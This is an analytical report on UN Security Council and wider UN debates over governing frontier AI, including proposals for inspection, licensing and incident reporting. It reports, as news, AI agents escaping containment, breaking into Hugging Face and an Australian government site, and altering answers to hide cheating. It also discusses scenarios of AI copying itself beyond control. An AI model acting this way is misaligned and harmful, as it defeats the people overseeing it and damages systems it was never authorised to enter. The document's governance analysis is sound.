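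VOA's *Ensuring Artificial Intelligence Remains a Force for Good* reports that Blinken told the December meeting that AI could make cyberattacks more destructive and harder to trace, and that repressive governments were using it to target journalists. Guterres called the combination of AI and nuclear weapons particularly alarming. By contrast, LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said there was no evidence that current AI posed an existential risk, or even a much greater threat than search engines and textbooks, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *9821st meeting* (2024).

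LeCun argued that AI systems did not understand the physical world, had no lasting memory and could not really reason or plan. His claim about planning was soon outdated, since the agents that broke into Hugging Face in 2026 coordinated an attack over several days. The comparison with textbooks has proved more accurate for complete beginners in a laboratory than for people writing a plan. LeCun also expected AI to surpass human intellectual abilities eventually, so his disagreement with Zeng was partly about timing. He also had a commercial interest in the subject. Meta was giving its models away, and he told the Council that free, open models would and should dominate.

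Li asked for large public investments and a multilateral research institute. The United States still favoured international work on AI. In *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*, Britain's deputy ambassador, Kariuki, thanked the United States for its leadership, including on the General Assembly's first resolution on AI. Russia accused Western countries of trying to dominate AI rule-making.

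### 2025: loss of control and an American refusal

South Korea held an open debate, a format in which countries outside the Council can also speak. Bengio told it that if trends continued, some AI systems could surpass most humans at most cognitive tasks in perhaps five to ten years. The automatic transcript, United Nations' *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (2025), has him describing three dangers:

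- A few companies, countries or individuals could use very capable AI to gain disproportionate economic, political or military power.
- Malicious users could find it easier to develop chemical and biological weapons or to carry out cyberattacks.
- AI systems could pursue goals that conflict with people's intentions, and in the extreme case operate irreversibly outside anyone's control.

Bengio said governments needed to plan for the last of these even if its probability was small, because nobody could reverse it. He asked for international red lines and for technology to verify agreements, since rivals would not trust each other. Guterres said that AI must never make it easier to acquire prohibited weapons. Choi focused on access and wanted smaller models that poorer countries could afford to build.

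Before the Council's high-level open debate on AI, members broadly agreed that AI could threaten peace if people misused it, but they disagreed about what the Council should do. Some thought it had to follow the technology to prevent threats. Others preferred that the General Assembly and specialised forums handle the issue. Russia worried about prejudging talks already under way elsewhere, according to Security Council Report's *High-Level Open Debate on Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

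Nine months after Blinken chaired a meeting on AI, the new US government rejected international governance of the technology. NBC News' *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly* reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, opposed any effort by international bodies to control AI centrally. By contrast, China's vice foreign minister, Ma Zhaoxu, said the world urgently needed a consensus on governing AI, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025).

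The Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era* describes a joint statement on AI and international security that Slovenia, France, Denmark and Greece issued on 31 December. The four Council members issued it on their own behalf, not the Council's.

### Why France called the 2026 meeting

Barrot gave his reasons a month later in the article *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026). Models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside systems that summer, although both companies had promised to make their models more secure. He thought it naive to suppose that governments knew about every such incident. Another came to light on the day of the meeting, when the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an OpenAI agent had got into a government website in June and opened non-public files.

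This was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety of increasingly capable AI, according to Security Council Report, quoted in Stanciuc's *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (2026). *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), by New York University's Center on International Cooperation, reports that 128 of 194 speeches in the General Assembly's annual debate that week also mentioned AI, up from five speeches four years earlier.

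The Council invites outside speakers under rule 39 of its rules of procedure, which is unrelated to Article 39 of the Charter. It cannot put them under oath or make them produce documents. France chose the four speakers. FrenchWeb pointed out in *À l'ONU, les patrons de l'IA prennent place à la table des États* that none came from a Chinese laboratory, a European developer of frontier models or a campaign group.

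### What the four briefers asked for

Bengio said that AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated attacks and changed their answers to hide cheating. "They took actions that would be crimes if committed by a human," he told ambassadors. Many people suspected the companies of exaggerating the danger as a marketing stunt, and he replied that independent experts had confirmed what the agents did.

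He asked for independent evaluations, licences for the most advanced systems and legal liability for developers. Licensing would let a government stop a company before it went ahead with a system, whereas liability applies after the damage. Liability gives companies a reason to be careful about accidents they could pay for, but much less reason to worry about one so large that nobody could compensate the victims. Licensing is therefore more relevant than liability if the concern is a catastrophe.

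Bengio also rejected the companies' claim that competition forces them to hurry. He said the race came from their own choices and that they could slow down. Altman partly agreed, saying OpenAI had slowed its development before because of safety concerns and could do so again. Lautier, however, believes that none of these companies has ever slowed down. Outsiders cannot easily tell who is right, because they do not see what a company decides not to train or release.

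The Arabic newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat reported that Altman described two ways AI could go wrong. People could lose control of the future to AI, or one person, company or country could use the most powerful models to impose its views on everyone else. He asked for common ways to measure what models can do and to assess safeguards, rapid reports of serious incidents, and secure channels between governments and laboratories. He added that the standards should not protect established companies from competitors. They could do so, because large companies can afford compliance costs that would ruin a small one.

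Amodei, who spoke by video, gave the Council the most direct case for its own involvement. He named misuse by bioterrorists and loss of control as dangers too serious to leave to economy or communications ministries. He thought AI might need only a year or two, perhaps less, to become what he calls a "country of geniuses" in data centres. Borenstein and Peltz (2026), in *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk*, and Infobae's *Las empresas de inteligencia artificial aseguraron ante la ONU que necesitan supervisión* (2026) list his main requests:

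1. Countries should agree not to let AI build biological weapons.
2. They should work out how to verify what models are capable of.
3. They should set common standards for testing models for misuse and loss of control.

According to Lautier, he also proposed a limit, modelled on Cold War arms treaties, on how fast AI systems improve themselves. He said Anthropic would admit outside evaluators and give them access like a food inspector's.

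Of these requests, the ban on AI-made biological weapons would add the least law, because existing bans already cover weapons made with AI's help. A new agreement would make a difference mainly if it obliged governments to regulate developers, for example by making them test each model for dangerous biological knowledge before release. In that case the ban would depend on the other two requests. The speed limit would be harder still because, while arms inspectors could count missiles, nobody has agreed on a unit for how fast an AI system improves itself.

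Delangue disagreed with the others about restricting access. He told the Council that AI had attacked his company, Hugging Face, but that the company's use of AI to defend itself mattered more. According to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, Hugging Face used a Chinese model because it had fewer restrictions than comparable American tools. Restrictions that keep a model from discussing an attack also hinder the people trying to stop it. Delangue concluded that unequal access to AI was a bigger danger than powerful AI, and he asked for more transparency across the industry. He also complained that some reporting frightened the public by describing AI in human terms and using science fiction images.

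His company hosts open models, so it benefits if governments accept this argument. The argument is still good for cyber security, where a defender with the right tool may be able to repair a flaw within hours. It is weaker for biology. A new vaccine takes months at best, so a tool that helps attackers and defenders equally could leave the attackers well ahead.

### What the Council's members said

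France had to explain why AI was a matter for the Security Council rather than the General Assembly or a technical agency. It argued mainly that AI gives more people access to dual-use expertise in cyber security, biology and chemistry. Before the meeting, an unnamed European diplomat raised a different concern with Reuters, asking whether algorithms reacting to each other could one day start a war, according to The Straits Times' *AI leaders to brief UN amid warnings the technology could slip beyond human control*.

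Barrot compared the moment to the beginning of the atomic age and wanted countries to write common rules through the UN. According to Xinhua, he said that AI's capabilities must not grow faster than people's ability to understand and control the risks. Dual-use knowledge is the easier part of the French case, because the Council has dealt with the spread of weapons for decades. That part does not cover an AI system that acts against everyone's wishes, which was supposed to be the subject of the meeting.

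Kratsios answered that rapid progress was no reason to pause AI or to constrain it with new global structures. He said each country should legislate for its own citizens. "You cannot govern technology you do not understand," he said, and he wanted the UN to help countries share good practice and build their own expertise. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Trump said the United States was well ahead of China and that he would not stifle a technology he considered bigger than the Industrial Revolution.

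Kratsios also spoke of American leadership in "superintelligence". RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* explains that Trump had announced this as the official American word for AI the day before. His use of the word did not mean the United States had built AI far beyond human abilities.

His point about understanding has some merit. The Council has no technical staff to judge claims about frontier models, and any permanent member could veto the repeal of a bad rule. But a lack of understanding is a poor reason to oppose incident reports and independent tests, since governments would learn from both. He objected mainly to an authority above national governments, and better knowledge would not resolve that objection.

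China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for closer international cooperation that gave equal weight to development and security. He mentioned better regulation, emergency response and work across borders. China also objected to pressure on countries to choose a side and promoted its open models. These positions suit China, whose companies compete with American ones for customers abroad, but they were also a clearer offer to cooperate than Washington's.

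Russia wanted humans to keep control of AI, with each state deciding how. Its position on national control was closer to that of the United States than to that of France. Its representative said that any dialogue had to proceed by consensus and take place only between governments, which would leave less room for people like the four briefers.

Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the company heads had made clear that governments could not leave it to them to prevent disaster. He promised to put a single set of global safety standards at the centre of Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027.

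The elected members took different positions. Denmark wanted global governance, regulation of large technology companies and a role for civil society. Latvia proposed an informal group of experts to continue the Council's work. Greece thought the Council should consider AI's effects on peace without replacing the bodies that write technical rules, and warned against putting AI into nuclear command.

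Pakistan said that a joint slowdown by the leading laboratories must not become a new way of controlling access, an objection the briefers had not fully answered. The Democratic Republic of the Congo added that developing countries should not merely use technology designed elsewhere and apply standards they had little part in writing. A safety agreement among those already ahead could preserve their lead, even unintentionally. Developing countries would have more reason to support limits if the agreement also gave them access to safe models and a say in the tests.

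The meeting ended without a vote or a resolution, according to Bénin Web TV's *À l'ONU, OpenAI et Anthropic alertent sur une IA qui pourrait échapper au contrôle humain*. France had planned it as a briefing, so the Council was not trying to adopt anything.

### What the Council would have to find under Article 39

A "threat to the peace" is the only one of Article 39's three findings that could plausibly fit an AI danger. The General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression requires a state to use armed force, so neither a company nor a piece of software can commit aggression. The Council has kept the third finding, "breach of the peace", for wars such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait.

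The Security Council can find a threat to the peace even when nobody caused it on purpose, as it did in 2014 with the Ebola epidemic in West Africa. An AI system that no one controls could qualify in the same way. The precedent is limited, however, because the Council asked countries for help against Ebola and did not impose measures under Chapter VII.

The Council could make this finding most easily for weapons. Resolution 1540 already calls the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a threat to international peace. The Council could add that some AI models increase this threat, and then require every state to make developers test them and restrict dangerous uses. France's dual-use argument would support this finding.

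If an AI agent escaped its developers and carried out an attack, the Council would have to judge whether the consequences endangered relations between states. The incidents of 2026 fall well short of that. Hugging Face found that the agents had affected five datasets connected with their test. The Australian case crossed a border and involved a government, but the website held health statistics. An agent that shut down a neighbouring country's power grid would be a much stronger case, especially if that country believed a rival government had ordered the attack.

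To act before any such attack, the Security Council would have to find that the development of certain AI systems is itself a threat to the peace. The Charter does not rule this out, and resolution 1540 also responded to something that might happen. But the finding would be about lawful businesses, and the evidence does not show how likely a disaster is. Members who doubted the danger could reasonably ask what the threat to the peace was.

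It would make little legal difference if the actor were a company. The Council has had states freeze the assets of businesses it linked to terrorism, and it could have them regulate or stop an AI developer. Software is more difficult to act against because it has no assets to freeze and cannot obey an order, so any measure has to target the people who run it or own the computers. If an AI system had copied itself to machines in several countries, governments might not know who those people were.

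The Council would also need to know what had happened. An AI agent may attack a foreign network because of a faulty test, because it has a misaligned goal or because an intelligence agency told it to, and the intrusion may look the same to the victim in all three cases. Investigators could use the developer's records to tell them apart. Article 34 of the Charter lets the Council investigate a situation that might endanger peace without first making a finding under Article 39, but the developer's government would still have to let investigators in.

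The United States could veto binding Chapter VII measures against an American company. Article 27 requires a country that is party to a dispute to abstain when the Council votes on a peaceful settlement, but the rule does not cover such measures. Given what Kratsios told the Council, the American veto is a more immediate obstacle than any gap in the law.

### The five gaps in the Council's practice

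The most detailed study of these problems is Center on International Cooperation's *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict*, published in 2026. It argues that the Council knows about AI but has not organised itself to deal with it. The Council expects to respond to actors it can identify and conduct it can attribute to them, while conflicts involving AI often depend on private companies and on systems that outsiders cannot inspect. The study identifies five gaps:

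1. The Council has no regular source of technical advice on the risks.
2. It does not consistently consider AI when it discusses particular countries and conflicts.
3. Its existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible for harm involving AI.
4. It has not worked out what AI means for findings under Article 39.
5. It has fallen behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as preventing conflicts and monitoring sanctions.

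The study proposes regular briefings, better use of the Council's existing expert groups and a clearer account of how Article 39 applies. It does not recommend a new Council body, because the permanent members would have to agree on one and currently do not. Members might start with AI tools for peacekeeping and prevention, which fewer of them oppose. They had already held an informal session on such uses on 2 September 2026.

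These proposals are realistic, but they suit AI in wars better than the danger Bengio described. An expert group monitoring sanctions on one country could report that a militia had bought AI-guided drones, but it would have no reason to examine a laboratory in California. The lack of technical advice may be the easiest gap to close, since the Scientific Panel already exists and the Council can invite its co-chair at any time. But the panel is not allowed to study military uses of AI.

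### Whether debate creates norms

The centre's study also argues that the Council's debates matter even when they produce no decisions. Customary international law develops when states follow a practice and accept that the law requires it. Governments add to the evidence of both when they repeat an idea such as "meaningful human control" in Council debates, Assembly resolutions and UN reports. Repetition also makes other positions harder to defend politically, and the idea may eventually enter a treaty.

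This is plausible for human control of weapons, which many states have supported for years in similar words, but much less convincing for frontier AI. Few governments have told the Council that the law already obliges them to license AI models or test them for loss of control. They have mostly said that somebody should create such rules, which suggests that the rules do not exist yet. A state can also usually avoid being bound by a custom if it objects clearly and consistently while the custom is forming, and the United States has now told the Council two years in a row that it objects to global governance.

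The debates may have had a more modest effect on what governments consider normal to discuss. In 2023 an academic raised extinction and superintelligence at a meeting that was mostly about other things. By 2026 a permanent member had devoted a whole meeting to loss of control, and the heads of two leading AI companies had publicly agreed that the danger was real. The agents' behaviour that summer probably contributed more to this change than the earlier meetings did.

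### After the September meeting

The Council does not appear to have adopted anything on frontier AI between the AI meeting and early December 2026. According to UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026), it had been due to adopt a presidential statement on terrorism on 11 September, twelve days before the meeting, after reportedly tense talks about the statement's wording on new technology. Terrorists' use of AI is an easier subject for the permanent members than limits on their own companies.

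The clearest agreement that autumn was made outside the Council. Before Trump met the Chinese leader Xi Jinping on 24 September, their governments had discussed notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. By 8 October, the Center on International Cooperation was describing a narrow deal between the two countries on such incidents. The deal could help prevent either government from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack. Other countries whose systems an agent might enter, such as Australia, would not automatically learn of incidents through the deal.

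At the end of October, Barrot called the Council meeting the first stage of an international effort to regulate AI. He said the effort would take time but was irreversible. Denmark, Greece and Pakistan, three of the elected members that spoke about AI in September, leave the Council at the end of 2026. Latvia stays for another year. It could start its expert group without a vote, with whichever members want to join, as Germany and others did for climate change in 2020.

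## Why UN discussion has produced few binding rules, and proposals to change that

By early December 2026, no UN body had adopted a binding rule written for AI. The usual explanations are opposition from the leading AI powers, the veto, company secrecy, small budgets, scattered mandates and slow procedure. Each is partly true, but a good explanation also has to account for the strict rules the UN has made on dangerous technologies with the same veto and much the same procedures.

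### Testing the explanations

Opposition from the leading AI powers probably explains only part of why UN discussion has produced few binding rules on AI. In the Security Council that September, the White House adviser Michael Kratsios warned that dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. President Trump had given a reason the day before, when he told the General Assembly, "Whoever wins superintelligence wins," as ITWeb reported. A government that believes this won't want inspectors slowing its companies down. But American opposition is fairly recent. In December 2024, when Washington favoured international work on AI, the US secretary of state chaired a Council meeting on the subject, and that led to no binding rule either.

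The veto and the consensus rule let a reluctant country stop a binding rule, but they don't explain why it is reluctant. On 30 November 2026 the Security Council held its tenth straw poll on who should succeed António Guterres, whose term ends on 31 December. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led with 11 votes to four. But two of the four votes against her came from permanent members, and a candidate needs nine votes and no veto, according to Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026). If the five permanent members struggle to agree on one appointment with a fixed deadline, they will find rules for AI companies harder still. Yet the same five allowed resolution 1540 to pass in 2004, and governments negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention, which provides for inspectors, in a Geneva forum that works by consensus.

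Governments also know much less about frontier AI than the companies do. The Scientific Panel could examine the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents only because the incident had become public. This lack of access makes rules hard to check, but states can still adopt them. They banned biological weapons in 1972 without any right to inspect laboratories. And thirteen years of talks on autonomous weapons have not produced a treaty, even though governments know a great deal about their own.

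Small budgets explain some of the thin work, such as the Scientific Panel's hurried first report. But the Security Council needed hardly any money to adopt resolution 1540. Money affects how well a body prepares a rule and follows it up more than it affects whether states will accept the rule.

Scattered mandates have left gaps, such as the one between UNICRI's CBRN network and its AI centre, but they do not rule out strict regulation. Nuclear weapons are subject to some of the strictest rules in the world, even though responsibility for them is split among the IAEA, the test-ban organisation, the Security Council and several treaties. Autonomous weapons have had dedicated talks since 2014 and still have no binding rules of their own.

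The Biological Weapons Convention is the best example of slow procedure. Its parties have spent almost four years designing a science review, two decades after an attempt to add inspections collapsed. But the UN can act quickly. On 28 September 2001, 17 days after the attacks on New York and Washington, the Security Council unanimously adopted resolution 1373, which required every state to freeze terrorists' assets and make financing terrorism a crime.

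In the successful cases, the strongest states wanted the rule. Resolutions 1373 and 1540 restrain terrorists and smugglers, whom no Council member was defending. The United States and Russia agreed to destroy huge stocks of chemical weapons, but by the early 1990s their armies no longer valued them much. By contrast, a rule on frontier AI would mainly restrict American and Chinese companies, and both governments see AI as a source of national power.

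Opposition from the leading powers, exercised through the veto and consensus, therefore probably explains most of the gap. The American attitude of 2024 is consistent with this, because supporting discussion committed Washington to very little and nobody had yet asked it to accept a limit. The other explanations would matter more if the Council wanted a rule on frontier AI, because it would have no agreed draft, no technical staff and no way to inspect a laboratory.

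### What discussion can do

That lack of preparation is also the best argument for holding discussions before governments are ready to adopt rules. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, and the Soviet authorities admitted it publicly only two days later, after Swedish instruments had detected the radiation. Five months after the explosion, governments adopted a binding convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. They could move that fast partly because negotiators could base the treaty on non-binding guidelines the IAEA had published in 1985, which covered which releases to report and what to say about them.

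A shock does not always produce a treaty so quickly. Covid-19 spread around the world in early 2020, but the members of the World Health Organization did not adopt a pandemic agreement until May 2025, and they left the details of how countries share pathogens and vaccines for later talks. The pandemic agreement asked more of governments, because sharing scarce vaccines is a greater sacrifice than warning neighbours about a radioactive cloud. If a worse AI incident happens, governments could probably adopt a duty to report such incidents faster than any other rule, and a draft written beforehand would help.

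Discussion also spreads knowledge about AI to countries without an AI industry. More than 20 countries, including China, have nominated centres for a UN-supported network on building AI skills, according to Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026). The Secretary-General has also promised recommendations for a global fund for AI. An official who understands how companies test a model can ask better questions about it. But these benefits come slowly, and running a centre takes much more work than nominating one.

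Agenda-setting is the easiest of these benefits to measure but the hardest to interpret. The number of speeches mentioning AI in the Assembly's general debate rose from five to 128 out of 194 in four years. But the count of five dates from two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the number would probably have risen sharply even if the UN had never held a meeting on AI.

The count also gives a passing sentence the same weight as a detailed proposal, and the 128 presumably include Trump's speech against global control. It can't show how many governments would vote for a binding rule, or what they would give up to get one.

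### From the 1946 plan to nuclear inspectors

People who want a stronger system often cite the IAEA as a model. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, made the comparison in September 2026 when he proposed an international institution for AI, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The agency's history is a less reassuring precedent than the comparison suggests.

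The commission that the General Assembly set up in January 1946 was supposed to bring atomic energy under international control. The American proposal grew out of the Acheson–Lilienthal report of that March, which the physicist Robert Oppenheimer helped to write. The report argued that inspectors alone could not enforce such control. If every country could run its own enrichment plant, inspectors would have to work out what each plant was really for. The report proposed that an international authority control the uranium mines and run every plant that could make bomb material. Any such plant in national hands would then be a violation, whatever its owner said about it, and inspectors would only have to find it.

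Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the commission on 14 June. Countries that broke the rules would face penalties that no permanent member could veto, and the United States would give up its bombs once the system was working. Andrei Gromyko replied for the Soviet Union five days later that countries should ban and destroy the bombs first, and that the permanent members should keep their veto.

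On 30 December the commission approved a report based on the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. In June 1948 the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution endorsing the commission's work, and it tested its own bomb the following year. The plan would probably have failed however well it was drafted, because Stalin already had a weapons programme and the United States was not going to give up its nuclear monopoly based on trust alone.

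The IAEA came out of a different bargain. In December 1953 President Eisenhower offered to share peaceful nuclear technology, and the agency was founded in 1957 to help countries use it and to check that they did not use the help for military purposes. At first its inspectors saw only what a government had agreed to show them, starting with small reactors. The non-proliferation treaty, in force since 1970, made inspections of all nuclear material compulsory for most countries, but it exempts the five that had tested a bomb before 1967. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme from them. In 1997 the agency approved a model agreement that gives inspectors access to more places, but countries can choose whether to sign it.

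Compulsory inspections came 24 years after the first plan and have never applied to the countries that were ahead. An AI agency built on the same pattern would inspect every country except the United States and China. It might help somewhat against misuse but would do very little to prevent loss of control, because almost all of the most capable systems are in those two countries.

The bargain behind the International Atomic Energy Agency may be the more useful precedent. Countries accepted its inspectors partly because they got reactors and training in return. Many developing countries want access to AI badly enough to consider a similar exchange, so an AI agency could attract members long before it had much power.

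### What an AI inspector would have to check

Nuclear inspectors can weigh the material they monitor. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, and it designs its checks to detect a loss of that size in time. For AI, an inspector might check at least three things: the chips, the finished model (stored as a file of numbers called weights) and the training run that produces it.

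| What to check | What helps an inspector | What gets in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium and enriched uranium | Scarce, physical and radioactive; hard to make without large plants | Secret plants; material that a country never declared |
| AI chips | A handful of factories make the best ones; large clusters need a lot of power | The same chips run ordinary services; smugglers can move them |
| Model weights | A digital fingerprint can confirm that a file is the one evaluators tested | Anyone with access can copy the file, or alter it after the test |
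| Training runs | The largest take weeks or months in big data centres | From outside they look like other computing; a developer can split them between sites |

According to Legit.ng's *UN Secretary-General Race*, Rafael Grossi, who runs the IAEA and is a candidate to lead the UN, told a candidates' debate in July that an "IAEA for AI" would be difficult because AI development is so diffuse. He preferred a shared platform for working out rules of behaviour. His objection holds for finished models, which spread easily, but it is weaker for the largest training runs, because few companies can afford them.

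A bigger problem is that AI has no equivalent of the eight kilograms of plutonium. Physics fixes the amount a bomb needs, but the amount of computing a dangerous model needs keeps falling as methods improve. If efficiency tripled every year, a training run that needs 10,000 chips today would need about 1,100 in two years and 370 in three. An agency would have to keep lowering its threshold, and would eventually be inspecting universities and ordinary businesses.

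Researchers have proposed ways to check training runs without watching the engineers at work. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit suggested that chips occasionally save a record of the weights they are working on. Inspectors would examine a sample of chips, and the developer would have to show which training run each record came from. The inspectors could then rerun parts of the training to check the developer's account. The method needs trustworthy chips and a fairly complete list of who owns them. Companies and intelligence agencies would also object to how close it brings inspectors to trade secrets.

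Even a perfect count of chips would not have prevented the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI was entitled to use its computers, and the failures were in how it trained its agents and isolated its tests. An inspector would have needed to see the test environment, the reward system and the logs. Such inspections are closer to aviation or food safety inspections than to accounting for nuclear material, and national regulators could begin them without waiting for a treaty.

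Banning the dangerous activity outright, an idea from 1946, would make an inspector's job easier because finding the activity would be enough to prove a violation. But countries would have to agree on what no company may do, and they are still far from doing so.

### The report on artificial general intelligence

The most ambitious written proposal came in May 2025 from an expert panel working for the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, an informal group of former Assembly presidents. Jerome Glenn of the Millennium Project, a network of futurists, chaired the panel, which had members working in both leading AI powers, the United States and China. The members included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, and Xue Lan, a policy scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

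Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks. The panel thought it could arrive within the decade. It warned that competition between countries and companies would encourage them to cut corners on safety, and it asked the General Assembly to hold a special session on AGI and consider four measures:

1. An observatory would track progress towards AGI and give governments early warning.
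2. A certification system would set out good practice and confirm that a developer's systems were secure and trustworthy.
3. A framework convention would fix shared aims in a treaty and leave the details to later protocols, with stricter measures for riskier systems.
4. A feasibility study would examine whether the UN should have an agency for AGI.

Framework conventions have a mixed record. Governments signed one on the ozone layer in 1985 and two years later added the Montreal Protocol, which eventually eliminated most of the chemicals responsible for ozone depletion. The 1992 climate convention took the same form, but emissions have risen for most of the time since. A few companies made most of the ozone-destroying chemicals, and substitutes were affordable. AI also has few producers, but the makers of the most capable models have no substitute they would be happy to sell instead.

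The term AGI is another difficulty because specialists disagree about how to recognise it. If a treaty applied only once AGI existed, companies could continue their work while lawyers argued about whether it did. Thresholds based on particular abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, would be easier to apply. The panel's report also has no official standing, because former presidents cannot put an item on the Assembly's agenda.

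By early December 2026 there was no public sign of a special session. Báo Quảng Ninh reported that Guterres had said in September that a serious international summit on AI would make sense at the right time, but that there was too little time to prepare one for that month's gathering of leaders. The Scientific Panel, which Bengio now co-chairs, does part of what the observatory was meant to do, but it came out of an older plan and has no special access to companies' data.

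### Guterres's risk management framework

Guterres made a more modest proposal in his last speech to the Assembly's general debate, on 22 September 2026. He called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, and for what he called responsible pacing of AI development. He reminded leaders that Cold War rivals had set up ways to avoid misunderstandings over nuclear weapons, ITWeb reported. He wanted the countries furthest ahead in AI to share information on emerging dangers and cooperate on testing.

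At a conference in Barbados in November, he asked member states to develop the framework "within the next year", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. According to Știrile ProTV's *Cursa contra cronometru pentru controlul IA. Apelul de ultimă oră al ONU*, the first steps he had in mind were common safety measures, a system for evaluating models, and minimum requirements for independent oversight.

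The main objection is that Guterres did not say who would appoint the overseers or what they could demand from a company, which are the questions governments disagree on. Without answers, the framework could end up voluntary, like the one an American standards agency published in 2023. A voluntary framework would still be of some use to governments that lack the staff to write their own, and the UN could use it as the draft it would need after a serious incident.

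The timetable is tight but plausible, because two scheduled meetings could take up the proposed framework. The next Global Dialogue is due on 3 and 4 May 2027. Ambassadors Cha Ji-hoon of South Korea and Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis are leading the preparations, according to The Korea Times' *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026). The review of the Global Digital Compact follows in the Assembly session that opens that September. In early December 2026, the framework was still only a request from an outgoing official, and no draft had been published.

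### The September declaration

Støre and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched their declaration in New York on 21 September 2026, two days before the Security Council heard from the AI companies. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 leaders, who represent 20 countries and the EU, since two are Finnish and one is the president of the European Commission. News reports often give the number of countries as 22. The countries include Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates.

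The leaders asked companies to accept mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to consider creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds.

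The signatories' request to companies is a little odd, because companies can only volunteer for tests, and the signatories could make them mandatory at home without asking anyone. They asked states only to explore the idea of the institution. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that they did not create an agency or specify the thresholds, and that the United States, China, Britain and France did not sign. Russia did not sign either, so the declaration began without any permanent member of the Security Council.

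The two organisers did not fully agree on where the institution belongs. Stubb preferred something like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the plan just because of its UN connection. Støre found the G7 and G20 groups of large economies more focused, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, which relays reporting by Politico. This flexibility is sensible given the White House's views on the UN, but it means that no organisation has the job of writing the first draft.

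Campaigners thought the declaration was too weak. In *Statement*, written for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) argued that every country should immediately require licences for AI developers, make executives criminally liable for significant harm and shut out companies that fail basic safety requirements. He also wanted a halt to AI that improves itself. The EU can seriously threaten to exclude companies because its market is huge, but a small country such as Iceland cannot do so alone. Small countries would gain most by acting together, so these national measures still need some of the coordination that Aguirre finds inadequate.

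Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin campaign group, made a different objection, arguing that governments are losing control of companies rather than of a technology, and that a global agreement would take years while the companies carried on. According to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*, he said the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking. He is right that enforcement could start sooner. The EU's AI Act already obliges developers of the most capable models offered in Europe to assess serious risks and report serious incidents. But fines deter a company that wants to stay in business, and they offer less protection against a mistake that nobody can reverse. They are also much harder to apply to a model that a company uses only inside its own laboratory in another country than to one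 it sells.

Guterres welcomed the initiative the same day, dpa-AFX reported. The declaration remained open to other leaders, but by early December there was no public sign that governments had begun to negotiate the institution.

### Washington and Beijing discuss a warning system

The United States and China have moved faster bilaterally, though on a narrower subject. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed an official AI dialogue in Beijing in May 2026 but did not formalise it. On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the dialogue now existed and that Washington had proposed a system for the two countries to notify each other of AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. By keeping export controls on advanced chips out of the proposal, as NDTV Profit's *US-China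 AI Deal To Open Communication 'Hotline'* reported, the American side removed the subject most likely to derail it.

Accounts of the summit later that week differ. CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that the two presidents had agreed on the channel. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy wrote in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit had ended without a formal AI agreement. Both can be true if the presidents agreed in principle but signed nothing, a reading that Bessent's later remarks support. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said on 10 November that the two sides had agreed to establish a direct channel and that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release.

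A week later, officials had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). These details matter because the first people to notice that an AI agent has escaped will probably work for a company, and their government can't warn the other unless someone tells it. Governments may also hesitate to report an embarrassing failure to a rival, especially if the agent has exposed a secret programme. Even if a government does try to use the channel, the other side may not answer. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

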